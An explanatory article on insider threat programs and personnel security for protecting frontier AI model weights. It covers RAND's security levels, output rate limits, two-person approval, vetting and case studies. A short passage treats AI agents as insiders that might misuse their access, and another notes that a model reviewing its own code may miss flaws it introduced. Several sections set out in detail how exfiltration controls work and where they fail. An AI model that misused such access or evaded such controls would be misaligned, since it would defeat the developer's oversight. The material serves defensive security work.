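# Insider threat programs and personnel security for protecting AI model weights

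## Who counts as an insider, and how insiders could expose model weights

An insider threat program is an organized effort to deter, detect and respond to harm by people an organization has trusted with access. It combines the work of security, personnel and legal staff. Governments developed such programs to protect classified information. Companies that train frontier AI models, the most capable of their day, now face a similar problem because some of their staff must work with a model's weights, and any of them could copy the weights or help someone else do so. Much of the response falls under personnel security, which consists of measures aimed at people rather than machines, such as screening, training, monitoring, reporting and protection.

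### What there is to steal

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. An engineer could remember the architecture, which is the structure those numbers fit into, but a frontier model's weights take up terabytes. The weights also hold most of what the developer paid for. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organization RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. It put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). Someone who steals the weights avoids the expense of data, research and training. They still need computing power and the architecture, though they may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

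Someone who obtains a copy of the weights also escapes the developer's control. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for abuse, close accounts and fix faults. It can do none of this for a copy on someone else's machines, and because the holder can duplicate the file at will, the developer has no way to find and delete every copy.

By 2024 RAND could point to one case, arguably two, of a leading model leaking irreversibly. These were Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Neither leak seems to have involved a break-in, and both apparently came through someone the developer or its customer trusted. Somebody posted LLaMA's weights online about a week after Meta began sharing them with researchers who applied for access. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

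A company cannot lock the weights away, because its staff need them for their work. A training run saves the weights at intervals, and engineers have to be able to restart from a saved copy when hardware fails. Researchers load them to fine-tune the model, test it for dangerous abilities or study its internal workings. Other engineers put copies on the servers that answer customers, which have to stay online. But RAND points out that few of these jobs require a person to read or copy the whole file freely. Most access controls take advantage of this by letting people use the weights without holding a copy. The architecture would be much harder to restrict, because far more people need to know it.

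### Who is an insider

An insider is a person with authorized access to an organization's systems, premises or information, who may do harm knowingly or unknowingly. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) quotes a similar 2012 definition from the US government's National Insider Threat Task Force, which covers anyone who uses authorized access to damage the country's security, whether "wittingly or unwittingly". Anyone with authorized access is an insider, whatever their motive or job title, including a contractor with a login or a customer's employee who holds an early copy of the model. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also counts a "special understanding" of the organization as a form of access, which would plausibly include people who have left but remember how its defenses work.

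So broad a definition puts very different people together.

- The malicious employee acts on purpose, for money, from a grievance or for a cause. "Malicious" fits some of them badly. Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official, sold counterintelligence secrets to Moscow, whereas Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, leaked classified files in the belief that the public ought to see them. From the defender's side both misused access that the government had given them.
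- The deceived or careless employee intends no harm at all. He types a password into a forged login page, or leaves a second copy of the weights on a badly protected server.
- The coerced employee knows what he is doing and would rather not do it.
- The placed agent was working for somebody else before his first day.

An outsider who logs in with an employee's stolen password is not an insider, although system records may show the same activity from the same account. RAND treats credential theft separately from the recruitment of people. Vetting cannot detect an intruder who never applied for a job, and it does little to prevent mistakes by honest employees. Limiting what any one account can do with the weights helps protect against intruders, recruited insiders, and honest mistakes.

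### How an attacker reaches the people with access

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of stealing weights, in nine categories. Five of them fall under human intelligence, the espionage term for getting information through people.

The first way insiders could expose model weights is by taking bribes from outsiders or cooperating with them. The Justice Department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo* describes how two Twitter employees, Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, passed nonpublic information about users, including dissidents, to Saudi officials. Abouammo had taken payments from a Saudi official, and in 2022 a jury convicted him of acting as an unregistered foreign agent, among other charges. Both men's jobs gave them access to user data but did not authorize them to look at those accounts for Saudi officials.

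Insiders can also be extorted, with a threat taking the place of payment. In the 1950s, Soviet intelligence photographed John Vassall, a clerk at the British embassy in Moscow, in sexual encounters with men, which were then a crime in Britain. It used the photographs to force him to hand over naval secrets, which he did until his arrest in 1962. Vassall had not set out to sell secrets, and a loyalty check when he was hired would have missed the danger because Soviet intelligence gained its hold over him later.

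In candidate placement, the attacker gets their own agent hired. Karl Koecher, a trained Czechoslovak intelligence officer, emigrated to the United States in 1965 posing as a dissident, became a citizen, and in 1973 became a CIA translator. The FBI did not arrest him until 1984. Placed agents can be excellent employees for years, which is partly why they are hard to find.

The other two routes involve the company as a whole. In an organizational leverage attack, someone with power over the company's business puts pressure on the company. In organizationally approved access, the company openly grants access, for instance to a partner, and that access creates the risk, so there may be no disloyal employee to find.

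A recruiter can hide whom he works for by posing as a journalist, headhunter or campaigner, and can fit his story to what the target already believes. An engineer who would never help a foreign government might help a stranger who seems to share his fear that one company is gaining too much power, or his belief that models should be free to everyone. AI companies employ many people with strong views on such questions, so screening only for greed or foreign sympathies would miss much of the risk.

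Insiders can also do harm outside the five routes. The experts RAND consulted saw insider threats across many of the nine categories, since someone already in the building or on the network can help with a physical or technical attack.

### RAND's scales for attackers and defenses

How much protection a company needs depends on who is trying to steal its model weights. RAND grades attackers by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is the protection needed against the attacker with the same number. The attacker scale is cumulative, so an OC4 operation can do everything an OC3 operation can.

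| Attacker | Typical example | Rough scale of one operation | Insiders at the matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: not covered |
| OC2 | Professional opportunist | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: outside the threat model |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | SL3: first level that should stop insiders |
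| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading state cyber agency | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million | SL4: state-backed recruitment |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5: state-backed recruitment with the greatest resources |

A company could therefore fully meet SL2 and still have no defense against a dishonest engineer. SL3 should stop an engineer who acts alone or for criminals. Defending against one backed by a foreign intelligence service requires SL4 or SL5.

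RAND based the security levels on experts' estimates of how likely a single operation was to succeed against an average technology company with only ordinary defenses. The experts scored every attack vector for each grade of attacker, from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high). RAND then assigned each protective measure to the lowest security level whose matching attacker scored above 1 on the relevant attack. For example, if extortion scored 1 for OC2 and 3 for OC3, measures against extortion would start at SL3. RAND adjusted the results in further rounds of consultation to account for how measures interact and for the value of having several layers in case one fails.

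The scores came mainly from interviews with 32 people. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, including eight in information security. The rest were government security personnel, industry security experts, independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. Most commented on fewer than half of the attack vectors, and RAND describes the published figures as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than true averages. The experts more or less agreed about ordinary hacking, but their answers about human intelligence varied widely. They still generally accepted that insiders were a significant risk and deserved serious effort.

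The experts' guesses are thin support for the parts of the scale that concern people. RAND looked for an actual example of each attack and found one for the vast majority, so the threats are real. But it had no measured outcomes for the defenses, so it could not show that companies at SL3 lose fewer secrets to their staff than companies at SL2, or by how much. RAND fairly replies that states conceal their best operations, so a count of detected thefts would be too low. But the same secrecy makes the experts' guesses hard to check.

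The OC3 grade also lumps disgruntled employees together with hackers and terrorists, and each score reflects whichever member of the group is best at that attack. The scores therefore don't show a security team what one unhappy engineer could do. The levels are best read as an informed ordering of threats and remedies, with considerable uncertainty about where any single measure belongs.

### Three test cases

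Linwei Ding is the clearest example so far of an insider taking AI secrets. Google hired him in 2019 as a software engineer to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centers. The job gave him access to confidential information about the hardware, the software platform and the AI models they supported, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*, which announced his indictment in March 2024. From May 2022 until the spring of 2023, he copied files from Google's network to a personal cloud account. During those months he was discussing a post as chief technology officer of one Chinese company and setting up another of his own. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer. By the trial, the count had reached more than two thousand pages, according to the Justice Department's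 *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, covering Google's custom chips, its networking hardware and the software that ties thousands of chips together.

On January 29, 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. On August 20, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions but left the theft convictions in place, finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Chhabria said the evidence suggested that Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years, but on September 1 Ding received a sentence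 of one year in prison minus a day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

Ding fits the definition exactly. He had authorized access, he used it for his own benefit, and the court found no proof that a government was behind him, which makes him the kind of insider that SL3 should stop. The case is weaker evidence about weights, because two thousand pages are a tiny fraction of the size of a frontier model, and a control that missed documents being copied slowly might well detect terabytes leaving the network. The case does show that an employee with a lucrative second career could keep copying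 sensitive files for most of a year.

No court has yet tested the allegations in the second case, and the defendant is presumed innocent. On or about September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Federal prosecutors have charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025, with using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications. He had no authority to enter the room or join meetings there, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which summarizes the prosecutors' October 13 announcement.

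ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that, according to officials, the aim was to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology. The alleged target was therefore conversations, not weights. RAND includes eavesdropping among its 38 attack vectors, but only as a step that brings an attacker closer to the weights, and the charge does not allege such a step. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) cites researchers who took the episode as a reason for tighter controls on what employees can reach. Tighter controls may be right in general, but this room was already off limits to the accused. If the allegation is true, his authorized access to the company's premises helped him get at conversations he had no permission to hear.

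The third case is AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. They now have logins and permissions much like those of staff, and Pistillo and colleagues argue that insider-risk programs should cover them, testing them before they get access and monitoring them continuously afterwards. Most official definitions of an insider use the words "a person" or "personnel", so a program that follows the wording closely would leave agents out. Much of the evidence that models would misuse such access comes from experiments designed to provoke misuse, and Pistillo and colleagues concede that these may not predict how models behave in ordinary use.

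## Limiting what any one person can do with the weights

A company can't know in advance which of its engineers will betray it, and it may not find out for months afterward. It needs some controls that work even when a trusted person is dishonest, frightened or fooled. These controls limit who can reach the weights and how much anyone can take, and prevent anyone from taking the most dangerous actions alone.

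### Least privilege and caps on access

Least privilege means giving each person only the access their job requires, for only as long as the job requires it. RAND calls for a crude form of this even at SL1, where the company sorts staff into a few roles, such as engineering or human resources, and sets permissions by role. At SL2, the whole development team may still have access to the weights, and researchers may copy them to other servers if every copy gets the same protection. At SL3, the first level meant to stop insiders, the weights are stored in a few centrally managed places, and researchers can no longer make extra copies for convenience.

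RAND also caps the number of people with each kind of access at SL3. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a system that limits its output. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and only 20 may be able to copy them. No outside service gets access. Permissions lapse unless the company renews them, and engineers view sensitive code through a browser instead of keeping it on their own machines.

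The pattern matters more than these round numbers: the more damage a kind of access could do, the fewer people have it.

### Using the weights without taking them

For most jobs, a company can offer permitted interfaces, which let people use the weights without being able to read or copy them freely. RAND suggests three kinds and recommends that every copy of the weights be accessible only through at least one of them.

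The narrowest interface offers only functions that the security team has reviewed and judged hard to abuse. A service for customers can accept text and return text. Researchers who fine-tune the model need more, so RAND proposes two further functions for trusted staff. One runs data forward through the model and returns the results from its final layer. The other sends gradients, the error signals that guide training, backward through the model and returns the gradients for the inputs. Neither returns the weights. Reviewers also have to consider repeated calls, because someone could copy the whole model by calling a function that returns one weight at a time.

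Researchers often can't predict which functions they will need, so RAND would let them run any code on a server that holds the weights, but limit the server's output. The server might have one connection that only takes in code and data, and another that returns results at no more than 400 KB an hour.

The most open-ended work can happen in an isolated room. Engineers there may do anything with the weights and produce unlimited output, because the output stays in the room. The computers have no network connection to the outside and no working USB ports, and security staff keep storage devices from entering or leaving. This assumes that people can't carry much away in their heads or on paper, which seems a safe assumption when the weights are terabytes of numbers. RAND finds the approach promising but expensive and hard to scale, and warns that hidden devices may become harder to rule out.

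Much everyday research meets none of these conditions. RAND notes that popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of a model's internal workings) gives users full access to the weights. It should be acceptable to use this software inside an isolated room, but researchers would have to go there to use it. SL3 would therefore disrupt work even for people who keep their access.

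A permitted interface can also protect the weights without preventing misuse of the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential for sending requests to models, and used it outside their assigned work. The key gave them access to models including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. This access stayed open for several weeks, until an outside tip in April 2026, but nobody took any weights. Other defenses may have helped, but it is hard to copy a model with a key that only lets its holder send requests.

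### How long a copy would take

An output rate limit caps how fast data can leave a system that holds weights. It relies on weights being enormous and most useful outputs being small. RAND points out that models still perform decently at 4 bits per weight, so if a model's weights fill 1 TB at 16 bits each, a defender should assume that a thief would settle for a 250 GB copy.

At 400 KB an hour, a server releases about 3.5 GB a year, so copying 250 GB would take about 71 years. RAND also suggests that each approved researcher could have a monthly quota of 1 GB. Copying 250 GB would then take about 21 years with one account, but five months with fifty accounts used together. Fifty researchers are unlikely to conspire, but an intruder who controlled many accounts could have the same effect. RAND would let 100 people have this kind of access, but gives 50 as an example of a hard limit on accounts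 with quotas. With 100 quotas, copying would take two and a half months.

Personal quotas therefore also need a cap on the total. RAND suggests keeping all output from such a system below 1% of the size of the weights each year, which for this model means 10 GB. At that rate, the copy would take 25 years. RAND's example quota exceeds that cap, since one researcher using all of it would take out 12 GB a year. A company with a model of this size would do better to set the total first and then divide it up. Split among fifty researchers, 10 GB a year is about 17 MB a month each, which is plenty for charts and summary statistics but very little for raw data from inside the model.

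| Limit on output | Data out per year | Time to copy 250 GB | Time to copy 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 KB an hour | 3.5 GB | 71 years | 29 years |
| One quota of 1 GB a month | 12 GB | 21 years | 8 years |
| Fifty quotas of 1 GB a month | 600 GB | 5 months | 2 months |
| Total cap of 1% a year | 10 GB | 25 years | 10 years |
| Total cap of 5% a year (SL4) | 50 GB | 5 years | 2 years |

The last column allows for a larger safety margin. Many models consist of parts that specialize in different inputs, and RAND warns that a thief with only a quarter of the weights might still gain dangerous capabilities. It advises defenders to assume that a model's effective size is at most a tenth of its size in memory. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) also supports a wide margin, but still ranks strict upload limits among the most straightforward and effective defenses.

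At SL4, hardware enforces the limit, for example through low-bandwidth cables, and the limit covers every network connection to the place where the weights are stored. RAND suggests a total of 5% of the size of the weights per year and says the threshold needs more research. At SL5, RAND adds a cap of 50 GB a month on everything that leaves an isolated network, including drives and paper documents, with an exception for moving the weights themselves in special protective hardware. For a 1 TB model, this cap allows twelve times as much data per year as the SL4 cap. The SL4 cap still applies to network connections, so for a model of this size the monthly cap mainly restricts what people carry out by hand. Several people have to review and approve each removal by hand.

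RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and barely disruptive, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. The harm depends heavily on what the system is for. A limit of 50 GB a year allows about 1,600 characters of plain text a second, enough for a chatbot to write about five replies at a time at 300 characters a second each. That would be workable for a research server but not for a data center full of paying customers.

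*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) argues that text generally compresses much better than weights do, so a company could compress its outgoing text and tighten its output limits without cutting what customers receive. It also sketches a design in which a weaker model handles the conversation. That model sends questions to the strongest one, gets back answers of strictly limited size, and writes the full reply itself. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes combining output limits with checks on the model's answers, and letting messages leave the server only in response to a request.

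At least one company, Anthropic, has begun to use such limits. In May 2025 it described "preliminary" controls on the data leaving the environments that hold its weights. The controls can block unusual traffic, and Anthropic expects the limits to eventually become low enough that a thief would struggle to copy the weights before someone noticed. An early benefit was that the company had to work out what data was leaving its systems and how.

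Output limits do little to protect small secrets. The two thousand pages that Linwei Ding took from Google would come to perhaps 6 MB as plain text, which could pass through a limit of 400 KB per hour in 15 hours. A valuable algorithmic secret may be only a couple of lines of code, as Thiergart (2025) points out in the talk *Security*. Thiergart is a co-lead of the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group working on defenses against top-priority state attacks. Output limits would also stop protecting weights if much smaller models became dangerous, as RAND acknowledges.

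### Requiring a second person

Multi-party authorization requires two or more people to approve a sensitive action. At SL3, RAND calls for at least two people to approve any update to sensitive code, with no way to bypass them, such as a command that forces a change through. Several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve each full copy of the weights, for instance for a new data center. They approve a fixed number of copies, and the company keeps a record. SL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours before changes to the code that controls access to the weights take effect. At SL5, nobody, however trusted, may work with the system alone.

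A simple calculation shows how much protection a second person adds. Suppose each person with access has a 0.1% chance per year of being compromised, whether through money, pressure or deception, and that these risks are independent. The 0.1% is an assumption, since nobody has measured the real figure. The chance that a group of *n* people contains at least one compromised person is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, and the chance that it contains at least two is 1 − 0.999ⁿ − *n* × 0.001 × 0.999ⁿ⁻¹.

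| People with access | At least one compromised in a year | At least two compromised in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.46% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.02% |

With 100 people, requiring two for each sensitive action cuts the yearly risk about twentyfold. Shrinking the group to 20 cuts the one-person risk by a factor of five and the two-person risk by a factor of 25, because the number of possible pairs falls from 4,950 to 190. The two measures therefore work better together than either does alone. The two-person figures overstate the danger in one respect, since two compromised people may not know of each other.

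But this reasoning depends heavily on the assumption of independence, and there are good reasons to doubt it. The same recruiter may approach several people. A foreign service that has won over one engineer can ask which colleagues are in debt or unhappy, and approach them next. Because companies look for similar things in candidates, a service can also train agents for a whole industry, and two of them might end up on the same team.

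If people are compromised independently, a group of 100 that already contains one compromised person has about a 5% chance of containing another that year. For a group of 20, the chance is about 1%. If help from the first recruit raises that chance to 10% in both groups, the yearly risk of a compromised pair doubles to 0.95% in the large group and rises tenfold to 0.2% in the small one. The small group is still safer, but by much less than in the table.

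An intruder who controls two employees' stolen laptops needs no accomplice, because they could propose a malicious change from one and approve it from the other overnight. RAND's 24-hour delay is meant to give other staff time to notice and block such a change. Physical security keys also help. When employees request access to the weights, Anthropic requires a security key, a justification and a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically.

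The approver may also be honest but inattentive, and one who approves every request adds almost no protection. If approvers miss one harmful request in twenty, a company with 100 insiders faces a 0.48% yearly chance that a lone bad actor gets past them, which is as large as the chance of two compromised people in the independent case.

AI-written code may make careful approval harder. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merges into its production systems. In 2025 the company was also using Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. This could give human reviewers more time for important changes. But a model that reviews its own code may miss the flaws it introduced, so a company shouldn't count that review as an independent check.

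*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft from the SL5 Task Force, addresses some of these weaknesses. It builds on guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, which advises organizations to consider rotating approval duties to make collusion harder. For operations on the weights, the draft requires at least one of the two people to hold the company's highest internal clearance. It also suggests splitting cryptographic secrets so that neither person can act without the other.

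### How many people need access

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights cannot be secure unless that number falls drastically, for example to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Thiergart gave the second group some support in a 2025 talk, arguing that the extreme compartmentalization typical of US insider programs would reduce AI companies' productivity too much.

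RAND replies that better interfaces can ease much of this trade-off. A hundred researchers behind a strict output limit may well pose less danger than twenty engineers who can each copy the weights. So part of the dispute is about what "access" means, and a company that reports only how many people have it omits the more important information about what each of them can do alone.

For models in everyday use at SL5, RAND proposes keeping the weights almost entirely out of human reach. They would be held in a machine-learning version of the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses a secret without revealing it. The device would run the model and allow limited fine-tuning, but it could not output the weights to anyone. RAND knew of no existing example in 2024 and left open how such devices would share weights during training.

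In a 2026 draft, Thiergart and colleagues propose putting every system that needs direct access to the weights inside a "Weight Enclave", an isolated zone within a network that has no outside connections. RAND's SL3 lets a company choose between running only reviewed code and limiting output, but the enclave requires both. Staff may not write and run code interactively inside it. Every program must pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature before it runs, and hardware limits how much data can leave. Two authorized people must be present at all times in the secure areas that house the network.

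Researchers would run faster experiments outside the enclaves, in the wider isolated network, where they can use code that has not passed the full review. Companies could save bandwidth by summarizing results before sending them out of an enclave, or by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers.

How much these limits would burden a company is still uncertain. The draft does not yet set bandwidth thresholds. Any transfer above the limit would have to travel on encrypted physical media, which Thiergart and colleagues concede may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. Thiergart's talk also raised the question of whether a company could keep running a model for users at all under SL5.

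## Vetting, monitoring and supporting the people with access

Even strict access limits leave a few people able to do great damage. At SL3, up to 20 people can still copy the weights, and somebody has to write and review the code that enforces every other rule. The company has to judge whether it can trust these people when it hires them, and again throughout their employment.

A background check at hiring comes too early to catch the more likely problem, because for most attackers it is easier to bribe or extort an existing employee than to get their own agent hired. Experts consulted by RAND gave an OC3 attacker, such as a criminal syndicate, a 60–80% chance of success through bribery or extortion, but at most a 20% chance of getting its own agent hired. All three methods scored above 80% only for the top-priority state operations at OC5.

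### What RAND asks for at each level

At SL1 and SL2, personnel security is mostly training, plus fake phishing emails to find out who needs more of it. SL3 adds an insider threat program. The company runs a background check on every employee, and every six months it extensively screens anyone with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. RAND refers companies to government guides instead of listing what this screening should include, so two companies could both claim to do it but check quite different things.

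At SL3, the company also trains staff to recognize recruitment attempts and report anything suspicious, and it promises to investigate their reports. The security team may test staff by staging suspicious approaches to see whether anyone reports them. The company tells employees that it monitors their use of the weights, because monitoring can deter them only if they know about it.

One of RAND's suggestions could discourage employees from reporting their own mistakes. At SL2, RAND wants employees to be able to report a lost laptop without blame. At SL3, it suggests warning them that the company will aggressively prosecute tampering with sensitive files, even when the cause is negligence. An engineer who has left a copy of the weights in the wrong place might reasonably keep quiet after this warning. It would be safer to reserve the threat of prosecution for deliberate acts and cover-ups.

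At SL4, everyone with access to the internal network or code comes under a program at least as strong as the US National Insider Threat Policy. People with direct access to the weights come under something like the Personnel Reliability Program, the US military's scheme for people who work with nuclear weapons, if possible with help from counterintelligence agencies. RAND adds occasional integrity tests because some kinds have deterred misconduct, though it concedes that it is unclear how well they predict behavior. Staff also get instructions for reporting outside the company, for instance to the FBI, in case the suspect is a senior executive.

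At SL5, senior officials and people who handle sensitive material receive physical protection and counterintelligence support, which makes them harder to threaten. Any system with access to the weights needs protection equal to that for Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information, a US category for closely held intelligence, but RAND does not require the staff to hold government clearances.

### The National Insider Threat Policy

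In October 2011, the year after WikiLeaks began publishing Chelsea Manning's files, President Obama ordered agencies with classified networks to set up insider threat programs. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011) begins with that order and includes the policy and minimum standards that followed in November 2012.

The head of each agency names a senior official to run the program. This official must consult the agency's lawyers and its privacy and civil liberties staff, and must report every year on progress, resources and obstacles. The program monitors what people do on classified networks. It also brings together records that usually sit in separate offices:

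- Security staff supply reports of foreign travel and contacts, financial disclosures and polygraph results.
- Network staff supply audit data, print logs and records of unauthorized storage devices.
- Human resources supplies payroll and disciplinary files, and requests to do outside work.

Most of these records mean little alone. Many honest people download files late at night or have a second job. But an analyst who sees both in one person's records has a reason to ask that person about them, as someone might have asked Linwei Ding.

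A concern may begin with a colleague's report or a network alert. Program staff then gather the relevant records and do a preliminary review. If they think there may be a threat, they refer the case to counterintelligence, security, the inspector general or law enforcement. They must document each step and resolve the matter promptly. Employees sign a statement acknowledging that the agency may monitor them and use the results against them. Only authorized people may see those results.

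The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) is still organized around the same elements, but agencies were slow to put them in place. Many were still working to meet the 2012 minimum standards when the government's task force introduced a more ambitious framework in 2018. An AI company starting from nothing would probably need years too.

### The Personnel Reliability Program

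The nuclear program assesses more than loyalty, because a loyal person who drinks heavily or is severely sleep-deprived is still dangerous near a nuclear weapon.

A certifying official must approve each candidate. According to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program PRP Explained* (2025), the official reviews the investigation behind the candidate's security clearance, reads personnel and health records, checks qualifications and interviews the candidate. Everyone selected is subject to drug testing, and people in certain nuclear command-and-control posts may also face random polygraph tests. After certification, the official and others must keep the person under "frequent and consistent" observation.

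If doubts arise, the official can suspend the person from nuclear duties before anyone has established what happened. The person may then return to duty or lose certification, which may later be reinstated. The Department of Defense's *DoD 5210.42-R* (2006), an earlier version of the rules, covered disqualification, removal and reinstatement in a single chapter.

All this takes a lot of administration. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024), which adapts the rules for one service, is 68 pages long. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5210.42* (2016), a senior health official advises on the medical standards for judging candidates.

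Suspension may be the most useful part for an AI company to copy. An engineer who is going through a bitter divorce or has just been threatened by a stranger could give up access to the weights for a month and keep the same job and pay. But this works only if the engineer isn't penalized for the pause. If people who ask for one later miss out on promotions, others will learn to hide their problems.

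### What colleagues notice

To support its reporting measures, RAND cites a US defense study in which people had noticed concerning behavior before the arrest in almost 40% of cases. For *The Resource Exfiltration Project*, Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues (2019) tried to collect every publicly known case of someone deliberately removing Defense Department information or property without permission. They included 83 people who were arrested after November 19, 1985, and had pleaded guilty or been convicted by the end of 2017. Two researchers separately coded each case on 392 variables, and a third settled any remaining disagreement.

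In 32 of the 83 cases, somebody noticed worrying behavior or a change in behavior, and in 23 of those 32, somebody reported it. In the other 51 cases, the researchers found no sign that anyone had noticed anything.

Only nine of the 83 thieves seem to have sought a particular job in order to steal. Money was the most common motive, with 40 cases, but few of the thieves showed signs of financial trouble, and Jaros and colleagues attribute the motive more to greed than to debt. A credit check would therefore have missed many of them. Twenty had suffered a setback at work, such as a demotion, that contributed to their decision to steal. Twenty-one had told someone other than an accomplice or handler what they were doing, most often a friend or colleague.

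Employers could respond to these setbacks at low cost. Jaros and colleagues recommend training the managers who deliver disciplinary notices to calm conflicts, and helping employees recover afterwards. They also want security staff to make sure that anyone who is fired no longer has access when they leave.

The study doesn't establish that reporting catches 40% of insiders, because it covers only people the authorities caught, and a colleague's suspicion may be part of the reason they were caught. But public records leave out a great deal, so the true share whom somebody noticed could be higher. All the cases also come from one government department. Most seriously, the study has no comparison group of honest employees, so nobody can tell how often a worried colleague is right.

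Lang (2019), who directed the research center behind the study, concluded that no single valid model can predict which individuals will become insider threats, because their motives and behavior vary so much.

### Why screening produces false alarms

When the thing a test looks for is rare, most of its alarms are false, even if the test is fairly accurate. The US National Research Council illustrated this in its 2003 review *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* with an imaginary workforce of 10,000 people, 10 of them spies. Examiners can choose how suspicious a result must be before someone fails.

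| Setting | Spies who fail | Honest employees who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Lenient | 2 | 39 | 8 |

At the strict setting, about 200 honest employees fail for every spy who fails, so a person who fails has a 0.5% chance of being a spy. The lenient setting passes nearly all the honest employees but misses eight of the ten spies. The review concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for agencies to rely on when screening employees.

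Ten in 10,000 is the same 0.1% risk assumed in the earlier calculation about second approvers. In a group of 100 people with access to the weights, about 16 honest people would fail the strict test, although there would be less than a 10% chance that the group contained a spy. If the company repeated the test every six months and the errors were independent, about 29 honest people would fail at least once in a year. RAND's six-monthly screening need not involve a polygraph, but the same arithmetic applies to other tests, including software that scores employees for suspicious behavior.

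The same test is much more useful on people already under suspicion. If 10 of 100 suspects are guilty, the strict setting catches eight and also fails about 14 innocent people, so more than a third of those who fail are guilty. Companies should therefore respond to an alert from general monitoring with a polite question, such as why a file moved, and keep intrusive measures for cases with other evidence.

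### How far the government model carries over

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private US employers from using polygraphs on job applicants or testing staff at random. It allows some tests when an employer is investigating a specific loss, including from industrial espionage, and reasonably suspects an employee who had access. An AI company therefore can't copy the nuclear program's random polygraphs.

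An AI company can't investigate people the way a government can. A government can check a name against intelligence files, and lying to its investigators is a crime. A private employer can, with the applicant's consent, buy a report on criminal records, past jobs and perhaps debts. Such a report is unlikely to reveal a relationship with a foreign intelligence service, and it may contain very little about someone who grew up abroad. The Americans with Disabilities Act also limits medical questions, which employers can generally ask current staff only when the job makes them necessary.

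Government vetting also gives employees some protection. Someone who loses a clearance normally receives written reasons and can appeal, and published guidelines list what counts against them. Most private employees in the United States have no comparable right, and a company can dismiss them over a suspicion it never explains. A company can still choose to offer written reasons and an independent appeal, and it ought to do so if it adopts government-style monitoring.

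The nationality requirement is the hardest part of the government clearance system to transfer to private employers. With rare exceptions, only US citizens can hold a clearance. Private employers generally may not reject people because of their national origin, or reject citizens, refugees and most permanent residents because of their citizenship status. The exceptions mainly cover security requirements that the government imposes. Excluding foreigners would also deprive laboratories of many of their researchers. In *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2024), the think tank MacroPolo estimated that 38% of the top AI researchers working in the United States had a first degree from China, and 37% had one from an American university.

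The defense study gives little support for such a rule. Of the 57 people whose origins Jaros and colleagues could establish, 40 were born US citizens, so excluding everyone born abroad would have missed at least 40 of the 83. The study can't show whether foreign-born employees pose a higher risk, because it doesn't count those who worked in the same jobs without stealing anything. Some foreign-born employees are in danger of being coerced through their families. RAND cites a report that Russia forced Ukrainians to spy by threatening to kill their families. An employee with relatives in reach of such a government needs a safe way to report a threat, and is less likely to use it if the company counts those relatives against them.

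These gaps are the best argument for government-backed vetting. Only a government is likely to know that an applicant has met a foreign intelligence officer, and a company facing an OC4 or OC5 attacker needs that kind of information. Common rules could also give employees the same right of appeal at every company.

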